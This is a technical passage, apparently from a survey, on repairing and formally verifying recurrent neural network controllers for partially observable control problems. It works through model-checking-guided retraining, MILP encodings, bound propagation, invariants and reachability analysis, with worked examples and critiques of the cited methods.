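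Simulating the network would have given roughly the same overall figure. Lexpop evaluates its networks this way, simulating 512 runs in parallel for 600 steps each and counting unfinished runs as failures. But the linear equations give an exact value for every pair of state and node. In the example, they show that the controller is at risk in (s₀, 0) and (s₂, 0), where it sometimes goes down, and that node 1 has no problem in s₁. These weak points can then be used to repair the policy.

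On small models, the check takes very little time. For navigation on a five-by-five grid, Carr and colleagues' whole procedure, including repeated retraining, took 312 seconds. Training took 66 per cent of that time, extracting the controller and applying it to the model took 26 per cent, and verification took 0.7 per cent, or just over two seconds. Extraction and verification take a larger share on larger models, because the chain can have as many states as there are combinations of model state, automaton state and node. For the same reason, controllers with more nodes can take longer to verify. In the worst case Hudák and colleagues observed, verification took six times as long with Alergia's controllers as with the smaller ones from the Gumbel-softmax network.

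## Repairing a policy that fails the check

The controller copied from the imitating network fails its check because its value is 7/9, below the required 0.9. The model checker's values show where the controller does badly, so they can guide a repair instead of training another network from scratch. Carr and colleagues built a repair loop around these values in 2019 and revised the loop in 2020 and 2021.

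### The loop as an algorithm

The 2021 version starts from a POMDP, a specification and a trained recurrent network. The user also sets an initial number k of memory nodes, an upper limit K on that number, a threshold η between 0 and 1, and a limit on the number of retraining rounds. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Extract a controller with at most k nodes from the network.
2. Build the induced Markov chain and check it against the specification. If the specification holds, return the controller and stop.
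3. Collect the critical pairs, which are the pairs of state and memory node from which the controller does worse than a set threshold.
4. Measure how random the controller's choices are at these pairs, as an average entropy between 0 and 1.
5. If the average is at most η and k is below K, increase k by one and go back to step 1.
6. Otherwise, generate new training runs that start from the critical pairs, retrain the network and go back to step 1. If no retraining rounds are left, stop without a result.

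Step 5 makes a finer copy of the network without changing it, and step 6 retrains the network. Step 6 takes longer. On the five-by-five navigation grid, training took most of the time, while finding the critical pairs and measuring their entropy took only seven seconds. Once k reaches K, the loop retrains the network regardless of the entropy.

The loop always ends, because k never falls and the number of retraining rounds has a limit. With one node at the start, at most eight nodes and ten rounds of retraining, the model checker sees no more than 18 controllers. (The papers' double use of the symbol B_h matters here too. If k counts bottleneck units instead of nodes, every pass through step 5 triples the number of possible codes.)

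The 2019 version had no entropy test. It first tried to repair a memoryless controller, and if that was not enough, an engineer wrote a memory update by hand and ran the loop again on the larger model. A second stopping rule let the user end the loop when the improvement from one round to the next became too small. In their experiments, Carr and colleagues left the bound λ open and always ran ten rounds, instead of stopping at the first success, to see how high the probability would go.

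### Critical states and critical decisions

If the agent must never crash, a single run with a crash is a counterexample. A bound such as P≥0.9(φ) allows some runs to fail, so no single run can refute it. The loop therefore uses a set of states as its counterexample.

Let v(s, n) be the probability that the controller satisfies φ from state s and node n. For a lower bound P≥λ(φ), a pair (s, n) that the controller can reach is critical if v(s, n) < λ′ for a chosen threshold λ′. For an upper bound on the probability of a bad event, the case Carr and colleagues (2019) describe, a state is critical if the probability of the event from that state exceeds the threshold. For expected costs or rewards, the threshold applies to the expected value.

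The threshold λ′ may differ from λ and may vary from state to state, but Carr and colleagues give no formula for it. Setting λ′ = λ everywhere ensures that the critical set is not empty when a controller fails the check, because the controller's overall value is an average over the start states and can fall below λ only if the value of at least one start state does. A lower threshold does not ensure this. For example, the imitating controller fails the check, but its values at the three start states are 2/3, 1 and 2/3, so none of them would be critical with λ′ = 0.6.

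Conversely, a controller that passes can still have critical pairs, as Carr and colleagues point out.

Their 2019 paper also calls the choice of action a on observation z a critical decision if the controller makes it with positive probability and it may lead from some state with observation z to a critical state. In the example, with λ′ = 0.9, the trap is critical because its value is 0. The imitating controller's choice of "down" in node 0 is a critical decision because it leads from s₀ and s₂ into the trap. Choosing "up" in node 0 is not critical, since it leads either to the goal or to s₁ in node 1, where the controller always succeeds.

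The word "may" makes the definition broad. On the slippery grid, walking past a critical cell counts as a critical decision even though the agent slides into that cell only one time in ten.

The trap helps to identify "down" as the bad choice, but the calculations below exclude it from the entropy average and from the starting points. The agent cannot leave the trap, so its action probabilities there have no effect, and it learns nothing from a training run that starts there. Carr and colleagues did not have to deal with this in their own example, because "always up" never reaches the trap.

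### More data or more memory

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For the controller's choice in node n on observation z, it is

H(n, z) = −Σₐ α(a | n, z) · log α(a | n, z),

where the base of the logarithm is the number of actions. It is 0 if the controller always takes the same action and 1 if all actions are equally likely. The loop averages H(n, O(s)) over all critical pairs (s, n) and compares the result with η.

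If the average is above η, the loop retrains the network. Carr and colleagues regard near-random choices at critical states as arbitrary, a sign that the network is extrapolating from inputs that were rare in training. If the average is at most η, the controller's choices are less random but it still performs badly, so the loop adds a memory node, on the assumption that the existing nodes are too few to represent the network's behavior.

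The outline of the 2020 paper prescribes more memory for high entropy and retraining for low entropy, but the paper's introduction and the formula in its main text prescribe the reverse. The 2021 paper adopts the formula's rule, which Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, including Carr, also give in 2023.

Carr and colleagues illustrate the test with "always up" in the five-state example. With a target of 0.9, its critical pairs are (s₀, 0) and (s₁, 0), both with value 0. The policy is deterministic, so the average entropy is 0. Because this is below η = 0.5, the loop adds a node and obtains the two-node controller that goes up, then down, and always succeeds. This works only if the network has already learned to go down on the second move, because an additional node can only copy the network's existing behaviour.

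A second node is not the only remedy, though. Consider a one-node controller that goes up with probability p < 1 and down otherwise. In s₁ it keeps trying until it goes down, so it succeeds with certainty. In s₀ and s₂ it succeeds exactly if its first move is up. Its overall value is

(1 + 2p) / 3,

which reaches 0.9 at p = 0.85. A little randomness would therefore have repaired "always up" without any memory. The entropy test cannot lead to this repair, because it treats randomness only as a symptom of poor training.

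High entropy can also occur because the copy has too few nodes, even when the network is well trained. Suppose the network is already perfect and always goes up first and then down, but the loop starts with k = 1. In 900 runs spread evenly over the start states, the network's 900 first moves are all up. In the 600 runs from s₀ and s₁, it sees blue again and goes down. A one-node copy that reproduces the average goes up with probability 900/1,500 = 0.6. By the formula above, its value is 0.73, so it fails, and its entropy at the critical pairs is 0.97. The loop responds with more training data, but the entropy stays high because the copy uses the same node for the first and second time it sees blue. The loop therefore never reaches the step that would add a second node.

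One could tell the two causes apart by also measuring the network's entropy. If it is low where the controller's is high, the controller is too coarse a copy of the network. Carr and colleagues measure only the controller's entropy, although they acknowledge that the right repair is harder to work out when a network uses one memory for several purposes.

Low entropy can also mislead. In RockSample, the expert never checks a rock because it sees the state. A network that imitates it faithfully may assign high probability to wrong actions, and adding nodes will not introduce checks that are missing from the training data.

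### Shifting probabilities at critical observations

The loop adjusts the expert before using it to generate new data. Where the expert would act differently in states that look the same to the agent, the loop tries to replace those choices with a single distribution over actions that works as well as possible across all of these states.

Fix a node n and an observation z with a critical decision. For each state s with O(s) = z and each action a, let

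q(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′, n′),

where n′ is the node to which the controller moves after z and a. This is the probability of success if the agent takes a once and then follows the current controller. For a lower bound on a good event, the new probabilities α(a | n, z) solve the following problem:

maximise over α the minimum over s of pₛ,
where pₛ = Σₐ α(a | n, z) · q(s, a) for every state s with O(s) = z.

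The probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1. The values v are constants from the last model check, so each pₛ is linear in α. The minimum is not linear, and the standard way to handle it is to add an unknown t, require t ≤ pₛ for every s, and maximise t. This gives a linear program with one more unknown than there are actions, which is easy to solve.

Carr and colleagues write the program without a memory node because the node is part of the state in their 2019 version. That version introduces the program for a specification P≤λ(ψ), an upper bound on the probability of a bad event. Maximising the minimum of pₛ is wrong for such a bound, because pₛ is then the probability of the bad event and the program pushes it up. The program should minimise the maximum instead. The 2021 paper keeps the formula and describes its purpose as improving the worst case, which is correct for a lower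 bound on the probability of a good event.

For the imitating controller in node 0, "up" leads to success with probability 1 from all three blue states. "Down" leads to success only from s₁. If x is the probability of "up", then pₛ is x for s₀, 1 for s₁ and x for s₂. The minimum is x, so the program sets x = 1 and the controller always goes up, which is the best first move.

However, the program optimizes only the next step, holding the values v fixed even though changing α changes them. This can make the controller worse. For example, the one-node controller that goes up or down with probability 1/2 has value 2/3, and from s₁ it always succeeds eventually. The program therefore computes a success probability of 1 for "up" from every blue state, and again sets x = 1. The new controller always goes up, and its value is 1/3, because success from s₁ depended on going down at some point.

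To avoid this, one would have to treat the values as unknowns too. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write out such a problem for expected rewards. Its constraints multiply action probabilities by values, which makes them quadratic and in general non-convex, so a solver can return a solution that is only locally optimal. Carr and colleagues use the simpler program and call its result a local improvement without any guarantee about global behaviour. A bad solution does limited damage in their method because it only shapes the next batch of training data, and the model checker examines what the network learns from that data.

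### New runs from critical states

Ordinary training runs begin in the POMDP's start states, so they include few examples of situations that the agent seldom reaches. The new runs instead begin in the states of the critical pairs, and the expert follows the adjusted probabilities at critical observations. Carr and colleagues say that this improves the policy at its weak points and gradually makes the expert's choices depend on what the agent observes.

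The 2020 version omits the linear program and restarts the original expert from critical states. In the five-state example this makes no difference, because the critical start states are s₀ and s₂ and the expert goes up from both. If s₁ were critical too, the difference would be large, because the original expert, restarted equally often from all three blue states, would again go up in two thirds of the runs. The network would keep learning the same probability of 2/3, however much data the loop added.

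A restart must also account for memory, because a critical pair consists of a state and a node that represents a history. If the new run begins in that state with an empty history, the network learns to associate the right action with the wrong history. In the example, "down" is the right move in s₁ after the agent has gone up once. A run that starts in s₁ with an empty history would teach the network to go down as its first move, which leads into the trap from s₀ and s₂.

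The 2019 version can avoid the problem because the node is one of the network's inputs. With a learned memory, the run would need a hidden state that matches the node, and Carr and colleagues do not explain how they obtain one. A simple solution would be to replay a history that leads to the critical pair and train the network only on the actions after it.

Finally, the restarts do not account for how likely each state is. For example, suppose an agent has one move and starts in one of two states that look alike, the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Going left succeeds in the first state, and going right succeeds in the second. The best policy always goes left and succeeds with probability 0.8. An imitating network goes left with probability 0.8 and succeeds with probability 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68.

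If the target is 0.8 and λ′ = 0.8, only the second state is critical, because the network's success probability in the first is exactly 0.8. The entropy is 0.72, so the loop retrains. The linear program finds that an even split between left and right maximizes the lower of the two states' success probabilities. After training on a new batch of runs from the second state, as large as the original training set, the network goes left with probability 0.65, and its overall success probability drops to 0.59. The repair raises the success probability in the rare state but lowers it in the common one. A round of repair can therefore make the controller worse, though the loop can avoid returning a worse controller by keeping the best one found so far.

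Carr and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could also start training episodes from critical states. Lexpop, by Hudák and colleagues, does not do this. For a single POMDP, it trains a policy, extracts a controller and checks it, all only once and without an entropy test or a linear program. It retrains only when one controller has to work for a whole set of models.

### The five-state example repaired

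A few assumptions make the whole repair simple enough to follow by hand. After every history, the network's action probabilities equal the frequencies in the training runs. The extracted controller has two nodes and copies the network exactly. Retraining uses the old and new runs together, and each new batch is as large as the original training set. The target and λ′ are both 0.9, and η is 0.5.

The original set has 900 runs, 300 from each blue state, and 600 of them go up first. It yields the imitating controller, which has the value 7/9 and fails the check.

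The critical pairs are (s₀, 0) and (s₂, 0), each with value 2/3. In both, the controller chooses up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3, an entropy of 0.918. This is above η, so the loop retrains. The linear program picks up, and the new batch contains 450 runs from s₀ and 450 from s₂, all of which go up first. The runs from s₀ then reach s₁, where they go down.

Now 1,500 of 1,800 runs, or 5/6, go up first. The formula (1 + 2p)/3, where p is the probability of going up first, also holds for the two-node controller, so the value rises to 8/9 (about 0.889), just short of the target. The entropy is still above η, and the loop adds a second batch of the same kind.

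| Training runs | Probability of going up first | Entropy at the critical pairs | Probability of reaching the goal | Check at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2/3 | 0.918 | 7/9 ≈ 0.778 | fails |
| 1,800 | 5/6 | 0.650 | 8/9 ≈ 0.889 | fails |
| 2,700 | 8/9 | 0.503 | 25/27 ≈ 0.926 | passes |

The third controller passes, so the loop returns it without computing the entropy. Its values at s₀ and s₂ are 8/9, which is below 0.9, so both pairs remain critical even though the specification holds.

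The assumption of an exact fit matters a great deal here. A real network only approximates the frequencies, and how closely depends on how long it is trained. The mixture of old and new data also matters. After a single round, a network fitted only to the new runs would always go up first, but on a larger problem it might forget what it learned from the old runs about other situations.

With a target of 0.99, the same repair would not finish. The old runs that go down first stay in the training set, so after m additional batches the value is 1 − 2/(9(m + 1)). After three batches it is 0.944 and the entropy has fallen to 0.41. That is below η, so the loop starts adding memory nodes, although two are already enough for a perfect controller. When k reaches its limit, retraining resumes, but the value is only 0.98 after ten additional batches, and reaching the target would take 22.

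### Counterexamples that include the stage of the task

For many temporal logic tasks, the state s and the memory node n do not determine how well the agent is doing. In the delivery task, the agent has to visit G1 before G2. Suppose it stands between the two places, in a node where the controller heads for G2. The agent is nearly finished if it has already been to G1 and is walking in the wrong direction if it has not, but the pair (s, n) is the same in both cases.

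The product of the model and the Rabin automaton distinguishes them because its states include the automaton's state q. In the task-aware variant, Carr and colleagues therefore collect critical triples (s, q, n). The value of a triple is the probability of reaching an accepting end component from it, or the expected remaining cost. In the delivery task, the triple in which G1 is still outstanding can be critical while the other is not.

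New training runs then start from both s and q, so the expert can determine which part of the task comes next. This helps even when the values don't depend on q. In the shuttle task, an agent that has not touched an obstacle has the same chance of success whether G1 or G2 is due next, because the formula only requires infinitely many visits to both and q is not an input to the controller. But the expert still needs q to demonstrate a sensible route.

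The network receives only observations and actions, so it still has to infer the stage of the task from its history. If a run starts in the middle of the task with an empty history, the network cannot determine whether the agent has already visited G1. The difficulty of restarting in the right memory node therefore also applies to the automaton's state.

The automaton adds nothing for ¬X U G, because the task is already to reach a target. Carr and colleagues make the same point about all specifications with a single "until" or "eventually".

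### Sound but not complete

The loop is sound because it returns a controller only after the model checker has confirmed that it meets the specification. A badly chosen threshold, a misleading entropy or a linear program that makes the controller worse can waste time, but cannot let a faulty controller through. Trying many candidates does not weaken the guarantee either, because the model checker's calculation is exact. With simulation, each additional candidate would be another chance for a bad controller to pass by luck. The guarantee applies to the extracted controller, however, and Carr and colleagues stress that it does not carry over to the network.

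The loop is not complete, and since the threshold question is undecidable, no algorithm that always stops could be complete in general. The question is decidable for reaching a goal with a fixed number of nodes, but even then the loop can miss a suitable controller. It examines only a few of the infinitely many controllers, and the data it generates may steer training away from the suitable ones.

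Stopping without a result therefore proves nothing about the POMDP. To find out whether the specification is achievable, a designer can check the expert first. No policy can do better than the best one that sees the state, so if the expert falls short of λ, no network can meet the specification. But an expert that reaches λ does not prove that a policy relying on observations can reach it too. In the two-state example above, an expert that sees the state always wins, while no policy that relies on the observations can win with probability above 0.8.

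## Verifying the recurrent network itself

A certificate for an extracted controller does not cover the original network, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to use the controller instead. The controller may perform much worse than the network, as in Koul and colleagues' Breakout experiment. Carr and colleagues' extraction method also needs a model with finitely many states, but a pendulum's angle, for example, can take infinitely many values. A proof about the network itself avoids both problems. It covers the trained policy, including everything in the hidden state, and the agent can keep using that policy.

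Since the hidden state is continuous, the methods below work with whole sets of hidden states, which they describe by inequalities.

### Unrolling the network

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, turned the recurrent network into a feedforward one, which has no memory and for which verification tools already existed. Their network updates its hidden state by

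hₜ = ReLU(W·hₜ₋₁ + U·zₜ),

where W and U are weight matrices and ReLU(x) = max(0, x) applies to each component. For a run of n steps, one writes n copies of the hidden layer in a row, feeds each copy's output into the next, and gives the whole network all n observations at once. Akintunde and colleagues proved that the unrolled network computes the same output as the recurrent one on every sequence of n observations.

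Extra units carry each later observation forward to the copy that uses it. One version, "input on start", multiplies every observation by U at the start and passes the results along. The other, "input on demand", passes the raw observations along and multiplies each one by U at the copy that uses it.

The tool then searches for a run of a given length that violates the specification. It writes the network, the environment and the negation of the specification as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a system of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the specification holds on every run of that length.

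Unrolling a network once for n steps adds memory units in proportion to n. The encoding grows faster in a control loop, because the agent acts at every step and each action needs its own unrolling. Later actions need more layers, and those layers carry more observations waiting to be processed. In Akintunde and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the number of variables grows with the cube of the number of steps. It rises from 273 for one step to 11,130 for eight steps with input on start, and to 4,970 with input on demand. The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

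The pendulum agent had 16 hidden units and could push left or right with equal force. The pendulum started at most π/64 to the right of vertical, and the tool checked whether it could be more than ε to the left after n steps. For n = 3 and ε = π/70 (about 0.045), the tool found a run in which the agent kept pushing left and the pendulum ended at −0.046. For n = 8 and ε = π/10, the solver took 693 seconds with input on start and 0.7 seconds with input on demand.

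Their specifications cover only "C holds after k steps" and "C₁ holds until C₂ does, within k steps". *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the method needs access to the network and a model of the problem. Extraction also needs the model, but an algorithm such as Alergia can treat the network as a black box.

### The closed loop as a system of inequalities

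In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) extended this work to several agents and to LTL formulas without a time limit. Their agents fit the tuple (N, n₀, α, δ) if N may be an infinite set of real vectors. In hidden state h, on observation z, the agent takes the action α(h, z) and moves to the hidden state δ(h, z). Both functions are deterministic.

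The environment's state s is a real vector as well, and the agent observes O(s). After action a, the environment moves to some state in a set F(s, a). The model assigns no probabilities to the members of this set, which makes the environment nondeterministic. One step of the whole system therefore leads

from (s, h) to (s′, δ(h, O(s))), for any s′ in F(s, α(h, O(s))).

With several agents, h and a contain the hidden states and actions of all the agents. The labels in LTL formulas become linear inequalities such as "the angle is at most 0.1". The system satisfies a formula only if every run from every permitted start satisfies it.

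The method requires that F, O, α, δ and the sets of starting states be piecewise linear, meaning that finitely many linear inequalities can describe them with the help of whole-number variables. A ReLU unit shows how. Suppose that its input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. With a variable b that must be 0 or 1, the inequalities

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·b, y ≤ x − l·(1 − b)

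say exactly that y = max(0, x). If b = 1 they force y = x, and if b = 0 they force y = 0. Every unit needs its own b at every time step, and with k such variables the solver may have to consider 2ᵏ combinations.

Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, had already set up the program more compactly. Their recursive encoding keeps the variables for the hidden state at step t − 1 and adds only the inequalities that link them to step t, rather than recomputing the hidden state from the first observation. The number of variables therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps.

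This encoding also shows why verification is decidable for bounded formulas, which refer to a fixed number of steps. We write the inequalities for that many steps, add the negation of the formula, and check whether a solution exists. The whole formula has to go into a single program, because separate answers for its parts do not determine the answer for an "or". If wind always blows the agent either left or right, "left or right" holds on every run, even though neither "left" nor "right" does.

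Verification is undecidable without a bound on the number of time steps. Recurrent networks with real-valued units can simulate any computer program, so deciding whether an output ever exceeds a threshold amounts to deciding whether a program ever halts. Hosseini and colleagues prove this using only one agent, in a fully observable environment that copies the agent's action into its next state. A finite-state controller is hard to find, but checking it against a finite model takes polynomial time. Checking a recurrent policy is undecidable even when the policy is already fixed, because its memory can store numbers with unlimited precision.

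### Bounds that travel through time

Solving a MILP is slow, so Hosseini and colleagues first try a faster calculation, bound propagation through time. It records a lower and an upper limit for every variable and uses these to compute the limits at the next time step.

Consider an agent with a single hidden unit,

h′ = max(0, 0.5h + z),

where the observation z lies between 0 and 1 and h starts at 0. Suppose that h is also the agent's command to a motor, which tolerates at most 2. The upper limit after one step is 0.5 · 0 + 1 = 1. After two steps it is 0.5 · 1 + 1 = 1.5, and after three it is 0.5 · 1.5 + 1 = 1.75. The motor is therefore safe for three steps, whatever the agent observes.

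In this case the limits are exact, since an agent that always observes 1 attains them. In larger networks they are often too wide, because separate limits for each variable ignore how the variables depend on one another. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and a memory m that starts at 0:

y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), m′ = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + m).

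y₁ never exceeds y₂, since both depend on the same inputs, and m stays at 0. But the limits alone, 0 to 1 for y₁ and 0 to 2 for y₂, allow y₁ − y₂ to be as large as 1, so the upper limit for m grows by 1 at every step. When the limits are too wide to prove the property, the method returns "unknown" and the property has to be checked with the MILP solver.

Even then, the limits are useful because they show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ equals x₁ + x₂ and its variable b is unnecessary. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting. In the motor example, 0.5h + z is never negative either, so adaptive splitting removes every b and leaves an ordinary linear program.

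### From finite runs to all time

The bound for three steps does not cover the fourth. The bound is 1.875 after four steps, 1.9375 after five, and 2 − 2^(1−t) after t steps. The motor therefore seems to be safe forever, but no finite number of such calculations proves it.

An inductive invariant can prove a property for runs of any length. It is a set of pairs (s, h) that contains every starting pair and that the system cannot leave in one step. For the motor, "h is between 0 and 2" is an invariant because h starts at 0 and, if h is at most 2, the next value is at most 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2. This proves □(h ≤ 2) with one application of the update rule.

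The hard part is finding the invariant. Hosseini and colleagues search in two ways:

- From below, they collect the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on, until a further step adds nothing new.
- From above, they start with all conceivable states and apply the system's step to the whole set until everything left satisfies the requirement. They check the states reachable in the meantime directly.

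Neither search would find the invariant h ≤ 2. The search from below adds a few more values just under 2 at every step. The search from above starts with the range from 0 to 10, and its upper limit falls to 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and 2.0625. These seven steps prove h ≤ 2.1, but the limit never reaches 2, so without that small margin the search could go on forever.

Hosseini and Lomuscio had used a simpler test in 2023. To prove "always C", they compute all actions that the network could take while the environment stays in C, then check that none of these actions leads out of C. The test is sound, but it fails whenever C is not invariant under those actions.

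Refuting "eventually ψ" requires an infinite run that avoids ψ. One can find such a run by searching for a lasso, a finite run that avoids ψ and returns to an earlier pair (s, h) of environment state and hidden state. Since the environment can repeat its choices, the run can repeat the loop forever. The hidden state has to return too, because otherwise the agent might act differently the second time.

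| Formula | How to prove it | How to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| ◇ψ | every run reaches ψ within k steps | a lasso that avoids ψ, or an invariant in which ψ never holds |
| □ψ | an invariant in which ψ always holds | a finite run that reaches a violation |

The lasso algorithm that Hosseini and colleagues published can wrongly refute a property. It tests whether the sets of states reachable at two different times overlap, but the overlap may come from two different runs. For example, suppose a number starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and grows by 1 at each step. The first two sets, [0, 1] and [1, 2], share the value 1, so the algorithm would refute "eventually at least 10". Yet no run ever returns to an earlier value, and every run eventually passes 10. Requiring a single run to be in the same state at both times fixes the problem. This requirement is easy to add to the recursive encoding because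 the encoding contains the variables for every step.

Formulas such as □◇G1 combine the two rows of the table. To prove □◇G1, it would be enough to find an invariant and show that every run from each of its states reaches G1 within k steps. Hosseini and colleagues' experiments include only bounded versions of such nested formulas.

### Carts, pendulums and a lunar lander

Hosseini and colleagues tested their tool on three control tasks from Gymnasium and one multi-agent task from PettingZoo, two standard collections of reinforcement learning environments. They replaced the trigonometric functions in the physics with piecewise-linear approximations and stopped any query still running after 10,000 seconds.

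In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart. The formula requires that the pole's angle always stay at most ε and that the cart always stay within 1 unit of the centre. As printed, it limits the tilt in one direction only. A network with two recurrent layers of 16 units passed for every ε from π/40 to π/10, and each proof took less than 12 seconds. A network with a single layer of 16 units failed every time. For a single layer of 32 units, the tool proved the strictest limit, π/40, in 41 seconds, but ran out of time on π/30 and π/10. These looser limits follow from the proof for π/40, so the running time depends on more than how strict the property is.

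The second task is to swing up a pendulum, which must eventually come close to vertical. For a network with 20 units, searches of up to 20 steps took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds. With two layers of 10 units, three of the four queries timed out. Because the pendulum's starting position is uncertain, the refutations in this experiment are reliable only if the implementation avoids the gap in the printed lasso algorithm.

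Lunar Lander allows a comparison with the older methods. The agent observes its position, its angle and whether its legs touch the ground, and wind makes the environment nondeterministic. The network has two recurrent layers of 32 units. These are the times in seconds to decide whether the lander's tilt is less than π/30 after t steps:

| Steps t | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive encoding (2023) | With bounds and splitting (2025) |
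|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

For this tilt limit, bound propagation alone settled the queries for one, two and three steps almost at once, but longer queries needed the solver. Hosseini and colleagues report an improvement over earlier work of up to an order of magnitude. The improvement over unrolling is far larger than that at five steps, but the improvement over the recursive encoding is only a factor of about 3.5 at ten steps.

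In the PettingZoo task, two or four agents try to cover landmarks without colliding, each with two recurrent layers of eight units. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the first agent keeps returning to a landmark and whether it reaches one and stays there, with time limits of up to nine steps. The running time grew almost exponentially with the limit. They report that the formula for staying holds and the one for returning fails. Staying implies returning under these time limits, so these results cannot both be right, and the two labels are probably swapped.

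### Invariants that grow with time

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use invariants to avoid unrolling the network. They replace each memory unit with an ordinary input and add one more input for the time. The resulting "snapshot" network is feedforward and barely larger than the original. An invariant limits the values the memory inputs can take at a given time, and an existing verifier then checks all time steps in one query.

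The invariants are linear. After t steps, a memory value is at most c·t, with a similar lower limit. For a single unit, a binary search finds c. The value tried is too small if the verifier cannot confirm that the limit is an invariant, and too large if the limit is an invariant but too weak to prove the property. With several units in a layer, changing one limit can invalidate the others, so a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) computes all the constants together.

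In the motor example, the first step can take h to 1, so c must be at least 1. The value c = 1 works, because if h ≤ t, the next value of h is at most 0.5t + 1, which is at most t + 1. But after 180 steps this invariant allows h to reach 180, although h never exceeds 2. Linear bounds suit memories that accumulate but are a poor fit for those that settle down.

Jacoby and colleagues found the same weakness in speaker recognition, where they proved fewer properties over longer periods. They checked whether small disturbances of a voice recording could change the network's answer. On a small network, their tool handled 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while Akintunde and colleagues' tool had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues also proved 1,919 of 2,850 properties on six larger networks, each with about 220 neurons but at most eight memory units per layer. The other 931 results were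 inconclusive because the network might have been vulnerable or the invariants too weak.

A controller's actions change its later observations, whereas a speaker recognition network does not influence the audio it receives. Limits on the controller's observations therefore cannot simply be assumed and have to come from an invariant that also covers the environment.

### A learned automaton as a guide

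Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, also learn a finite automaton, but only to search for errors in the network. Their networks accept or reject finite sequences of symbols, and a second automaton describes the sequences that the network may accept. The procedure is:

1. Angluin's L\* algorithm queries the network about individual sequences and proposes an automaton that imitates it.
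2. A model checker looks for a forbidden sequence that the proposed automaton accepts. If it finds one, the tool runs the network on it. If the network accepts it too, the tool reports an error and stops. Otherwise L\* uses the sequence to correct the automaton.
3. If the automaton accepts no forbidden sequence, the tool draws random sequences and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. It uses any such sequence to correct the automaton. If it finds none, it reports that the property holds.

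The two possible reports differ greatly in strength. A reported error is certain, because the network itself has accepted the forbidden sequence. "The property holds" means only that, with confidence 1 − γ, a randomly drawn sequence has a probability below ε of being a forbidden one that the network accepts. (The printed formula for the number of samples swaps ε and γ. This makes no difference in the experiments, where both are 0.0005.)

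The statement also depends on how the tool draws the sequences. By default, it picks each symbol uniformly and stops with a fixed probability after each one. If that probability is 0.1, only about 3 sequences in 100,000 have 100 symbols or more. A network could accept every forbidden sequence that long and still be well within ε = 0.0005. Errors on long sequences may be the ones that matter for a controller that runs for hours.

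Khmelnitsky and colleagues' method found errors in 109 of 138 test cases and took 21 seconds on average. Extracting an automaton first and then checking it found errors in only 30 cases and took 444 seconds. Random testing alone found errors in 122 cases and took 92 seconds, so the method missed errors in at least 13 cases where random testing found them. But the method's counterexamples were much shorter, with an average of 11 symbols instead of 111. In 81 of the 109 cases, the automaton also contained a loop that produced a family of errors. Khmelnitsky and colleagues leave agents that interact with an environment to future work.

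### Exact sets and longer horizons in 2026

In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compute exactly which states a ReLU controller and its environment can reach after a given number of steps. They can also work backwards from an unsafe region to find every starting state that leads there, rather than a single counterexample.

The method represents these sets as hybrid zonotopes, which combine continuous variables with variables that can only be −1 or 1. Each ReLU unit whose input may be negative or positive adds one such two-valued variable. To save time, the user can limit how many of these units the method treats exactly. For the others, it replaces the graph of the ReLU function with the triangle around it. If the input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the triangle has area −l·u/2, and the method keeps the units with the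 largest triangles exact.

The main example has two carts joined by springs. A recurrent network with four units models the carts' physics, another with eight units controls the carts, and the analysis covers five time steps. At the fifth step, nine units each need a binary variable.

*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug delivery system, explains that closed-loop verifiers usually stop at a finite horizon because their approximation errors accumulate from step to step. It points to an alternative in which an engineer first proves in a theorem prover that the system stays safe forever as long as every action obeys certain limits. A verifier then checks that the network obeys those limits, which does not require following the system through time. Researchers have demonstrated this approach on aircraft collision avoidance. For a recurrent policy, the verifier would have to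 show that the network obeys the limits for every hidden state it can reach.

### Which networks and environments qualify

The exact methods require ReLU or other piecewise-linear units. Carr and colleagues train long short-term memory networks, which use smooth functions that a verifier must approximate. The same applies to most physical environments. A proof carries over to the original system if the approximation encloses the true function; otherwise, it holds only for the approximation, however close that is.

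Size is a tighter restriction. The largest recurrent controller in these experiments has 64 recurrent units, and verifying ten steps of Lunar Lander already takes several minutes. Proofs for unlimited time exist only where a search happens to find an invariant.

The environments are also nondeterministic instead of probabilistic, so the answer concerns all runs. A positive answer is stronger than any probability bound, and it doesn't require knowing the probability of events such as gusts of wind. But these methods cannot establish a requirement such as P≥0.9(φ) when even one run violates φ. On the slippery grid, a single series of slides into an obstacle gives a negative answer, however improbable the series is.

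Randomised policies can fail verification in the same way. In the five-state example, an agent in s₁ that goes up or down with probability 1/2 reaches the goal with probability 1. If a verifier treats the random choice as nondeterministic, it must also consider the run in which the agent goes up forever. That run has probability 0, but it violates "eventually goal".

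## Computing finite-state controllers without a neural network

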